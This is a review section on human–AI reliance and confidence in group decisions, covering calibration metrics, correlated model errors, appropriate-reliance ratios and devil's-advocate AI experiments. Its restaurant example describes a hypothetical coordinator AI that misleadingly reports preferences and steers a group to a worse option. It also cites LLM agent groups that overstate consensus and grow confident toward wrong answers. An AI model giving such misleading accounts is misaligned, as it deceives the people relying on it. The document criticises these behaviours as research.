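The groups that chose a host city were mostly wrong, yet their members rated their own success highly, so confidence must come partly from things other than the quality of a decision. Experiments on individuals have found that people tend to be more confident when an AI's answer is longer or worded more confidently, and when several AIs agree. Hardly any studies have measured confidence in groups whose members watch one another accept an AI's proposal.

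### Four meanings of confidence

If the coordinator proposes 9:30 and Mara says she is confident, she could mean four different things.

| What Mara is confident about | A question that asks about it | How to check whether she is right |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | How sure are you that 9:30 is the best time for the group? | See whether a better time was available |
| The AI | How likely is it that the coordinator understood Tom? | Ask Tom |
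| Her own judgment | How sure would you be if you had to find a time yourself? | Let her schedule a few meetings alone |
| Using it again | How confident would you be using it next week? | Hard to check, because the answer is partly an intention |

Her confidence in the time could easily differ from her confidence in the coordinator. She may be sure about 9:30 because Ines suggested the same time, and still doubt that the coordinator understood anybody.

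Surveys often report just "confidence," so readers have to look up the question to see what people were confident about. Papachristou and colleagues asked about confidence in using the system. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* measures how sure people are of their answer before and after help from ChatGPT, and takes the difference. Common trust questions, such as those in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), ask whether the AI is trustworthy or whether people have a good feeling when relying on it. These come closest to measuring confidence in the AI, but researchers need to ask for a percentage if they want to compare that confidence with the share of answers the AI got right.

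### Calibration, and what to do without right answers

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose a group makes ten decisions, is 80% sure on average, and gets six right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 points, so it looks overconfident. But with only ten decisions, the gap could be chance, since a group that is right 80% of the time in the long run would get six or fewer right about one time in eight.

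Researchers usually sort decisions into bins by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where *n*ₘ is the number of decisions in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Say the group was 90% sure of five decisions and 70% sure of the other five. If it got three right in each bin, the error is half of 30 plus half of 10, or 20 points. If it got all five of the 90% decisions right but only one of the 70% decisions, the error rises to 30 points.

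The group's confidence is more useful in the case with the larger error, because the group can treat 70% confidence as a warning to check again. Researchers use the term discrimination for how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. They often measure it with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right decision had more confidence behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing, when the group gets three decisions right in each bin, and 0.92 when it gets one right in the 70% bin and five in the other.

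When a decision concerns preferences, confidence has to be tested against something other than accuracy. The team could predict, with 80% confidence, that all three members will still be content with the time on Friday, and count how often such predictions come true. But Mara may be content with 9:30 only because she never heard about eleven o'clock. Comparing 9:30 with the other available times would be a stricter test, but it requires access to everyone's private chats.

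Researchers can also count how often people switch to the option the AI favours. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that such measures don't require a correct answer. They show how much the AI influenced people, but not whether switching was a good idea.

### Longer answers and hedged answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans a language model's answers to quiz questions, usually with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants did not see the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. This probability separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78 depending on the model. When people had only the model's ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60,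 and they generally overestimated how often the models were right.

A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Long explanations typically had between 64 and 115 words, short ones had 24 to 34, and some answers had no explanation, only a statement of how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

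The wording also strongly affected people's ratings, which were lowest for answers that began with "I am not sure," higher for "somewhat sure" and highest for "sure." Readers evidently understand hedges, so a model can convey uncertainty by stating it. To estimate how much this would help, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation from existing ratings, and the models are from 2024 or earlier, but the result is mostly about how people read, so it should hold for newer models whose hedges match their internal confidence.

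Better-founded confidence did not lead to better answers, though, because participants knew too little about the questions to replace an answer they doubted. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes other experiments in which better-calibrated confidence scores failed to improve people's decisions. A group choosing a meeting time can more easily check a doubtful answer. If the coordinator writes that Tom might not be able to make 9:30, Mara can ask him.

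Explanations may affect people's confidence in the AI more than their confidence in their own decisions. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants' average confidence in their decisions was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, whether they saw one of two kinds of explanation or none. Confidence was higher when the AI was certain (about 5.9) than when it was not (between 5.5 and 5.7).

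### How an AI's confidence affects people's own

An AI's confidence might also change how people feel about their own ability. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 Americans to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, giving their confidence as a percentage each time. In the middle round they entered their own prediction before seeing the AI's, so the researchers could compare their confidence in their own judgment across all three rounds. The AI's predictions were right 80% of the time, and the average confidence shown with them was 80.4%.

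In the middle round, people's confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's. In the final round, when the AI was gone, it was still closer than at the start. The effects were modest (about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations) and similar whether the AI gave advice, shared the decision, or decided while the person watched.

Accuracy averaged 64% and did not change across rounds. At first, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this correlation nearly disappeared in the later rounds. In the middle round, about three quarters of participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving their confidence closer to the AI's made their calibration worse.

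Immediate feedback on whether each prediction was right weakened the effect. With feedback, the gap between people's confidence and the AI's no longer differed significantly between the first and last rounds.

The experiment has two gaps. No group completed all three rounds without an AI, so people might have grown more confident through practice. Everyone also saw an AI with the same average confidence. A stronger test would give half the participants an AI that states 60% confidence and check whether their confidence moves towards 60% instead.

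Li and colleagues also asked the people who used the AI as an adviser how confident they were in their final decisions after seeing its advice. Their confidence was on average only 3.0 percentage points from the AI's, compared with 7.9 for their initial predictions. Their final decisions agreed with the AI in 88% of cases, and the AI was right 80% of the time, so being about 80% confident in those decisions was probably about right. The same confidence would be unjustified for predictions they made alone. Researchers who asked only about "confidence" in a survey would therefore combine a sensible response to good advice with an inflated view of one's own ability.

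People's confidence in their own judgment affects how they treat advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people adopted the AI's answer in 82% of disagreements when they were least sure of their own, and in 36% when they were most sure.

People can learn to correct for an AI that sounds too sure. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right about which colour of dots was most common, using only the AI's stated confidence. With an overconfident AI, participants were right 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. Learning was harder when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of participants in that condition never really learned the pattern.

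These participants found out immediately after each trial whether they were right. Mara gets no such feedback, so an overconfident coordinator's effect on her could last a long time.

### When several AIs agree

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested advice from one, three or five AIs. Their 348 participants, recruited in Japan, each made 50 predictions about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 6, read the advice, and then gave both again.

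The advice came from decision trees, simple programs that sort cases through a series of questions, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Each tree was right in exactly 70% of cases. People were right about 64% of the time before seeing any advice.

Three advisers helped a little more than one in the income and dating tasks. Average accuracy in the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy in the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference in the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

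Confidence depended on how the panel split. The table shows the average change in confidence after advice and how often the majority would be right if each adviser were 70% accurate and made mistakes independently.

| Panel's vote | Majority right, if independent | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 93% | +0.51 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 2 to 1 | 70% | −0.21 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
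| 5 to 0 | 99% | +0.43 | +0.34 | +0.49 |
| 4 to 1 | 93% | +0.22 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | −0.62 | −0.41 | −0.14 |

If the AIs on a panel make errors independently, the strength of their advice depends only on the margin of the vote. A 4 to 1 vote is then as strong as a 3 to 0 vote, but it raised confidence much less, and none of the three increases was statistically significant. A 2 to 1 vote is as strong as advice from a single AI, yet in the dating task a single AI raised confidence by 0.31 points while a 2 to 1 vote lowered it. Losing confidence after a split vote may still be sensible, because panels probably split more often on difficult cases.

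Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that even a single dissenting AI can make people more cautious. Their results for confidence support this in panels of three but not in panels of five, where confidence still rose with one dissenter, though less than usual.

Dissent had a clearer effect on conformity. When people's first answer in the income task differed from the majority's, they switched 84% of the time if all three AIs agreed and 44% of the time if one dissented. Most worryingly, people in this task whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, compared with 60% when one AI agreed with them. The pattern was the same in the other tasks. Unanimous panels were probably seldom wrong, though, so these figures may rest on few cases per person.

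Some participants said they treated the majority as a kind of vote count, while others felt they had to go along with it. Giving the AIs names, photographs and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or how often people followed them.

People also react to whether an AI agrees with what they already think. *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis, found that when an AI contradicted people's diagnoses, they either became somewhat less confident or adopted the AI's diagnosis about as confidently as they had held their own. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who correctly switched to the AI's answer were no more confident than people who answered incorrectly.

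### What agreement among similar advisers is worth

The percentages in the table overstate the evidence if the advisers tend to make the same mistakes. Tsuchiya and Baba's decision trees all learned from the same 500 training cases, so some overlap is likely. A standard formula estimates how many independent advisers a panel is worth:

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

Here *N* is the number of advisers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten advisers count as ten independent ones if ρ = 0 and as one if ρ = 1. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same language model. At that correlation, ten copies count as about 1.4 independent forecasters, and three copies count as about 1.3.

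Using models from different companies protects against errors less than it would if the models made mistakes independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

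*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Some of that correlation must come from the events themselves, since even sensible forecasters will all get a surprising event wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) also warns that models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Either way, agreement between three AI opinions on a hard question is weaker evidence than it looks to the person reading them.

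Agreement among AI advisers is even weaker evidence if they have read one another's answers. Suppose one model proposes 9:30, a second agrees after reading the proposal, and a third agrees after reading both answers. The group sees three votes, but perhaps only one model has compared the members' preferences.

AI agents seem to agree too readily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), AI groups reached full consensus in 85% or 96% of discussions, depending on the model's mode, compared with 51% for the human groups they imitated. Their confidence can rise along with the agreement. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that AI agents' stated confidence rose by 10.5 points in discussions that ended in a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended in a right one. Agents that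 reached a right answer may have started out more confident and had less room to rise, but those that reached a wrong one still finished with confidence close to 90%.

So a coordinator that says three models checked its proposal should not make Mara much more confident, unless the models differ and worked separately.

### When members see each other accept

There is very little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 on how confidence spreads through a group of people using an AI. The large experiments on facilitators mostly measured what groups decided and how members felt about the discussion.

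In a study by Córdova and colleagues, groups with an AI facilitator sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice, such as "I can agree with A too," than unaided groups that exchanged the same number of messages. Members therefore saw more signs of agreement, even though unanimous groups were right about equally often with and without the AI. The surveys described in the paper did not ask how sure members were that they had chosen the right person. Answers to the closest question, about their own performance, did not differ between groups with and without the AI. Either the extra agreement did not make members more confident, or the question did not detect the increase.

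Research on human pairs without AI suggests that confidence spreads between partners. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes how partners' confidence ratings tend to converge over repeated decisions. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, groups tend to be more accurate and more confident than individuals, so some of their extra confidence is deserved. The effect may also extend to questions with no right answer. In *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information* (2025), people interpreted inkblots and were more confident in an interpretation if the comments they saw promoted it.

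These findings suggest that an AI's confident wording could make one group member surer, who could then make the others surer. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence. Researchers could ask members privately how sure they are when they first read a proposal, and again after they see their colleagues' replies. In half of the groups, the colleagues would write down their preferred option before seeing the AI's proposal. Their agreement would then be better evidence for the proposal, so it should raise members' confidence more. If confidence rose just as much in the other groups, people would be treating repeated acceptance of one proposal as several independent opinions.

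Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, analyse a similar problem on social media. In their model, people judge one after another whether a news story is true. Each person has a private impression and sees both the AI's verdict, which is the same for everyone, and all earlier judgments. The strength of a piece of evidence that is right with probability *p* is

*L*(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

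Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a person's own impression is right 65% of the time. In log-odds, the AI's verdict has a strength of 1.39 and the impression 0.62, so the verdict counts as much as about 2.2 such impressions. The first person to decide, if perfectly rational, would follow the AI whatever their own impression. The next person learns nothing new from that judgment, faces the same choice and also follows the AI. After a hundred people, the record contains a hundred matching judgments but no more evidence than the AI's verdict alone.

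Real people are less extreme. When Lu and colleagues fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment, the average person gave the AI less weight than their own impression, but the same weight as three to six other people's judgments combined. A minority relied on the AI enough to follow it immediately. Agreement among such people is some evidence that they are right, but weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who judged independently.

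Mara, Tom and Ines differ from that crowd because each knows their own wishes best. If Tom accepts 9:30, he can probably live with it, and his colleagues learn this more reliably from him than they could from any AI. But he might be accepting it because Mara and Ines already have and he does not want to be difficult. The coordinator could reduce that pressure by collecting all three replies privately and showing them together. Even three sincere acceptances would not show that 9:30 is the best time, because none of them has looked for another.

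## When a group should follow the AI: appropriate reliance

A group should follow an AI coordinator when its proposals are good and overrule it when they are not. Counting accepted proposals doesn't measure this, because people who accept everything also accept the mistakes. In experiments where the tasks have right answers, people often follow wrong advice almost as readily as right advice, and in one experiment groups followed both more often than individuals did. Reliance is harder to judge when decisions are about preferences, because someone first has to define what makes a proposal wrong.

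### Two ratios

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a way to measure appropriate reliance. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Two ratios describe what happens when the person and the AI disagree:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the AI's answer / times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

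relative self-reliance = times the person kept their own answer / times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Both would be 100% for someone who always knew when to switch. Suppose Tom predicts whether each of 100 deliveries will arrive on time, with help from an AI that is right 80 times.

| Tom's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | What Tom does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
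| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps his answer every time | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches 18 times | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps his answer twice | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps his answer every time | 0 |

Tom's final answer matches the AI's in 96 of the 100 cases. His relative AI reliance is 18 out of 20, or 90%, but his relative self-reliance is only 2 out of 10, or 20%, because he gave up eight correct answers to follow the AI. He ends up with 80 right, which is more than the 70 he would have got alone but the same as if he had copied the AI every time. He would have got 90 if he had switched whenever the AI was right and never when it was wrong.

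The ratios leave out the 70 cases in which Tom and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether he was relying on the AI or on himself. This is sensible, but it means that neither ratio counts the mistake when all the members of a group start with the same wrong idea and the AI confirms it, as it did for Tom ten times.

The two ratios add up to 100% for someone who switches at random, equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. Tom's add up to 110%, so he is only slightly better than random at telling good advice from bad.

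Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw the words that had influenced it.

| Measure | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
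| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

People who saw only the AI's verdict kept their first answer in 71.9% of cases when they were right and the AI was wrong, and in about 70% of cases when they were wrong and the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the second makes this doubtful. People seem to have been stubborn whether or not the advice was right. Highlighted words helped a little, widening the gap between the two rates to about 8 percentage points. Trust ratings were almost identical in the two conditions, so a survey about trust would have missed the improvement.

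Neither condition passed the paper's stricter test for appropriate reliance, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone.

### What reviews find

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance and tried various ways of improving it. Seven reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. Making people think a problem through before they accept an answer tended to help, while common kinds of explanation and displays of the AI's uncertainty made no difference. Twenty of the experiments used people without expertise in the task, and seven used a simulated AI, so the results may not apply to a committee that knows its subject.

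When people get better at accepting good advice, they can also get worse at rejecting bad advice, and vice versa. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that methods that force people to think first can reduce over-reliance but make people reject more good advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people were more likely to switch to right answers when explanations included examples than when they listed influential features. But people who saw examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. The sizes of both effects are very uncertain, with intervals from about 0 to 33 points for the first and from 1 to 25 points for the second.

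An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at spotting the AI's mistakes, because following the AI more improves the average score if the AI is usually right. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. However, explanations made people follow the AI more by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong. People corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

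*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the advice, which is a plausible reason for these mixed results. For example, highlighted words in a hotel review do little to help a reader verify the advice.

### Do groups resist bad advice better?

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether groups catch more mistakes than individuals. They asked 326 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The workers saw predictions from COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used for this purpose. Some workers decided alone, and others discussed each case in groups of two or three until they agreed.

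| Measure | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more than individuals did in both situations, but their accuracy was not significantly different. Neither groups nor individuals were good at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Individuals followed right advice 10 percentage points more often than wrong advice, and groups 8 points more often.

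One possible reason appears in the chat logs, where some groups used the AI's prediction as a starting point for discussion and some used it to break a tie. "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," one member wrote. Using the AI to break ties saves time, but it was right in only 57% of the cases the researchers had prepared, not much better than a coin flip.

The tie-breaking also points to a weakness in the comparison. Only groups had to agree before moving on, and that requirement may explain the difference better than how groups judge an AI. Participants also saw the AI's prediction before giving their own, so nobody can calculate the two ratios. Some who appeared to follow a wrong prediction would have made the same mistake unaided. The random assignment is weaker because 22 of the 93 individuals were people the researchers had meant to put in groups but couldn't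 match with partners in time.

Groups did better in other respects. They were more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the AI (4.09 against 3.81 out of 5). Individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. Four other measures of fairness showed no significant difference, so the evidence that discussion makes decisions fairer is encouraging but limited.

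Raees and Papangelis cite this experiment as evidence that a second opinion improves reliance. That claim is hard to reconcile with the finding that groups followed more of the wrong predictions.

Evidence from real workplaces is harder to interpret. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which child protection teams used an algorithm. Working in teams may have contributed to the algorithm's success, but the experiment could not directly compare teams with individuals.

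### What counts as wrong when there is no right answer

Raees and Papangelis point out that most measures of reliance assume a fixed correct answer and that the output of generative AI often has none. A group can still check a proposal against three standards:

1. The option meets the preferences that the coordinator claims it meets.
2. No available option would serve the members better.
3. The reasons are true and support the option.

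Under the weakest version of the standard about better options, an option fails if another would suit at least one member better and nobody worse. This version requires no judgment about whose wishes matter more, so people can agree on it even if they disagree about fairness. However, many options pass. If Mara loves an option that Tom can barely tolerate, it may pass because every alternative would please Mara less. A group that wants to rule out such results has to decide how to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

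Researchers could then adapt the two ratios. Each member would write down a preferred option before seeing the AI's proposal. The researchers would count how often the group adopted proposals that were better than its initial favourite and how often it turned down proposals that were worse. To score the proposals, they would need everyone's full preferences, which they could collect separately or assign to participants, as Papachristou and colleagues did in the scheduling survey.

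The following case shows why all three standards are needed. Mara, Tom and Ines are choosing between a Lebanese restaurant and a noodle bar. Each tells the coordinator privately that they would rather have noodles but are happy with Lebanese food if the others want it. The coordinator proposes the Lebanese restaurant because "everyone is happy with Lebanese food." All three accept because each assumes the other two want it.

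| Standard | Result | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the claimed preferences | Passes, since all three said they would be happy with it | Each member, for themselves |
| No better option available | Fails, since all three prefer noodles | Only someone who has read all three chats |
| Reasons are true and support the option | Passes, though the reason leaves out what matters most | Each member, for the part about themselves |

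In a survey, the members would probably rate the option, the reason and the process highly. Yet they relied on the coordinator when it served them badly, which is over-reliance, even though none of them was careless. *In Search of Verifiability* distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by whether it was a good strategy. Accepting was a reasonable strategy for Mara given what she knew, but it had a bad outcome. The coordinator is at fault because it had all three answers and could have compared them.

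By contrast, many groups in the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues made a good decision even though some members' acceptance was just as uninformed.

In the restaurant case, the coordinator could fix the problem simply by asking each person which place they would choose if only their own taste counted, then reporting that all three said noodles. This reveals everyone's answer. Few people would mind that for a dinner, but many would if the question were who should lead a project.

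### From "acceptable" to "trustworthy"

Favourable surveys invite the conclusion that members find the options and reasons acceptable, so the coordinator can be trusted. Spelled out, the argument needs several steps:

1. Members' ratings reflect what they really think.
2. An option that every member finds acceptable serves the group well.
3. Members notice when a reason is false or irrelevant.
4. A coordinator that did well on these decisions will do well on later ones.
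5. So members can trust the coordinator.

People's answers to a private survey predict only some of their behaviour, even though they have little reason to lie. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied on the AI more also followed its advice more, but the correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Ratings are even less reliable at work, where a junior employee may hesitate to call the manager's new tool unfair.

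An option can be acceptable to every member without serving the group well, because it only has to meet a minimum and may be worse than the alternatives. Tom can live with Lebanese food, but he would have been happier at the noodle bar. The best argument for treating acceptable options as good ones is that members know their own wishes better than anyone else does, and for a routine dinner, an option everybody can live with may be all the group wants. The difference between acceptable and good matters more when a system selects proposals by predicting approval, as the Habermas Machine does, because it will tend to find whatever people are readiest to accept.

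The claim that members notice bad reasons is more plausible for a group than for one person. If each member checks the sentence about themselves, the group checks every sentence, and no outside expert could do it better. But this works only if people check, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites further evidence that readers of long explanations tend to believe whatever sounds plausible. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research suggesting that people may also examine an AI's reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion, so a false reason for a convenient option is especially likely to go unnoticed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the AI's explanations more said they relied on the AI more, whereas people who used the underlying evidence said they relied on it less. This is only a correlation, and people who already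 doubted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence. Still, it is a reason to ask what members looked at before they gave a high rating.

People usually come to trust a colleague through a good record, and there is no reason to treat software differently. But group members seldom learn how good the AI's record is. After a hundred dinners at which nobody complained, the team knows that a hundred proposals were acceptable but not how many were the best available. New situations can also differ from the ones in the record. In a later experiment on reoffending, described below, researchers chose practice cases in which the AI was right 75% of the time. The real task included a kind of defendant absent from both the practice cases and the AI's training data, and for those defendants the AI was right 37.5% of the time.

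So the argument fails mainly where members can't see enough to judge, and a group can reduce that problem by auditing some decisions. It could pick one decision in ten at random, have the members agree to reveal their preferences, and look for a better option than the one the coordinator proposed. If members rarely find one, they have much better grounds for trusting the coordinator than a survey could give them. Without audits, it is reasonable to trust a coordinator with decisions that are easy to reverse, but high ratings alone don't justify trusting it with a promotion or a budget.

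### An AI that argues with the AI

Another safeguard is a devil's advocate, someone who argues against a proposal so that the group thinks harder about it. People who play this part often argue half-heartedly or worry about being disliked, and a language model avoids both problems. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested four devil's advocates built on GPT-3.5 with 350 people in 120 groups.

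Participants again predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each participant first answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction and discussed the case with the group, which decided by majority. Some groups also had a devil's advocate, which argued against either the AI's prediction or the majority's first opinion. One version of the devil's advocate posted three criticisms at the start. The other took part throughout, reading each message and replying only if the writer argued for the position it was challenging.

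Only the version that argued interactively against the AI significantly raised accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (interval 0.002 to 0.269). For yes-or-no decisions, this is probably no more than about 7 percentage points, or roughly half a decision out of eight. Since the researchers compared four versions with the unaided groups, a result this close to the significance threshold could easily be luck. The gain came mainly from the kinds of cases the AI had been trained on, not from the unfamiliar ones in which it was wrong most often. None of the versions clearly reduced how often groups followed the AI's wrong predictions.

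Participants who had the most accurate version of the devil's advocate rated their own performance and the quality of their teamwork lowest. This may be because a devil's advocate that questions every argument makes people notice how unsure they are, or because it is tiring. An organisation that used these ratings to choose a version would have rejected the only one that seemed to help.

### Support for a dissenter with less power

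A devil's advocate might also help someone who already disagrees but is afraid to say so. Lee and colleagues aimed to do this in a 2026 experiment with groups of three seniors and one junior. Everyone believed the seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus, and the role instructions led the junior to favour a riskier option. Each of the 24 groups made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI only posted its own objections to the majority view, every eight messages. In the other half, it also relayed the junior's private objections as its own.

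These are the juniors' average ratings from 1 to 7, and how much they wrote.

| Measure | No AI | AI's own objections | AI also relays the junior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The private channel was meant to protect juniors but left them feeling less safe and more marginalised. They wrote longer messages but not more of them, and the difference in length was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Judging from the interviews, one problem was that the seniors knew the messages came from an AI and felt free to disregard them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. When that happened, the junior behind the message had no chance to defend the argument in person. The channel also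 gave juniors more work, because they had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the AI and wait for its next turn.

Juniors liked the AI better when it raised only its own objections. Some said that it made the atmosphere more flexible and that they no longer stood out as the only one who disagreed. Their satisfaction with the final decision rose significantly compared with having no AI. But their sense of having influenced the decision did not rise significantly, and across the experiment about 80% of decisions went the seniors' way. The juniors may have been pleased to get a fairer hearing, but an employer could get equally high satisfaction ratings by using the same tool to keep dissenters content while ignoring them.

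These averages are imprecise because each AI condition had only 12 juniors, although the drop in how safe they felt was large and statistically clear. The experiment can't show whether the seniors should have listened, because the researchers assigned participants their preferences and neither the cautious nor the risky option was correct. The results may also differ outside Korea, where all the participants came from, or in groups where seniors know that a message might come from a colleague.

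The two experiments suggest a group should choose an AI critic according to the problem it has. A critic that objected to the majority made a lone dissenter feel better in Lee and colleagues' experiment but did not significantly improve reliance in Chiang and colleagues'. A critic that objected to the AI's recommendation may have improved decisions slightly while lowering opinions of the teamwork. Neither would necessarily have helped Mara, Tom and Ines, who had no majority to resist and no flaw in the stated reason to attack, but needed somebody to ask whether anyone would rather eat somewhere else.
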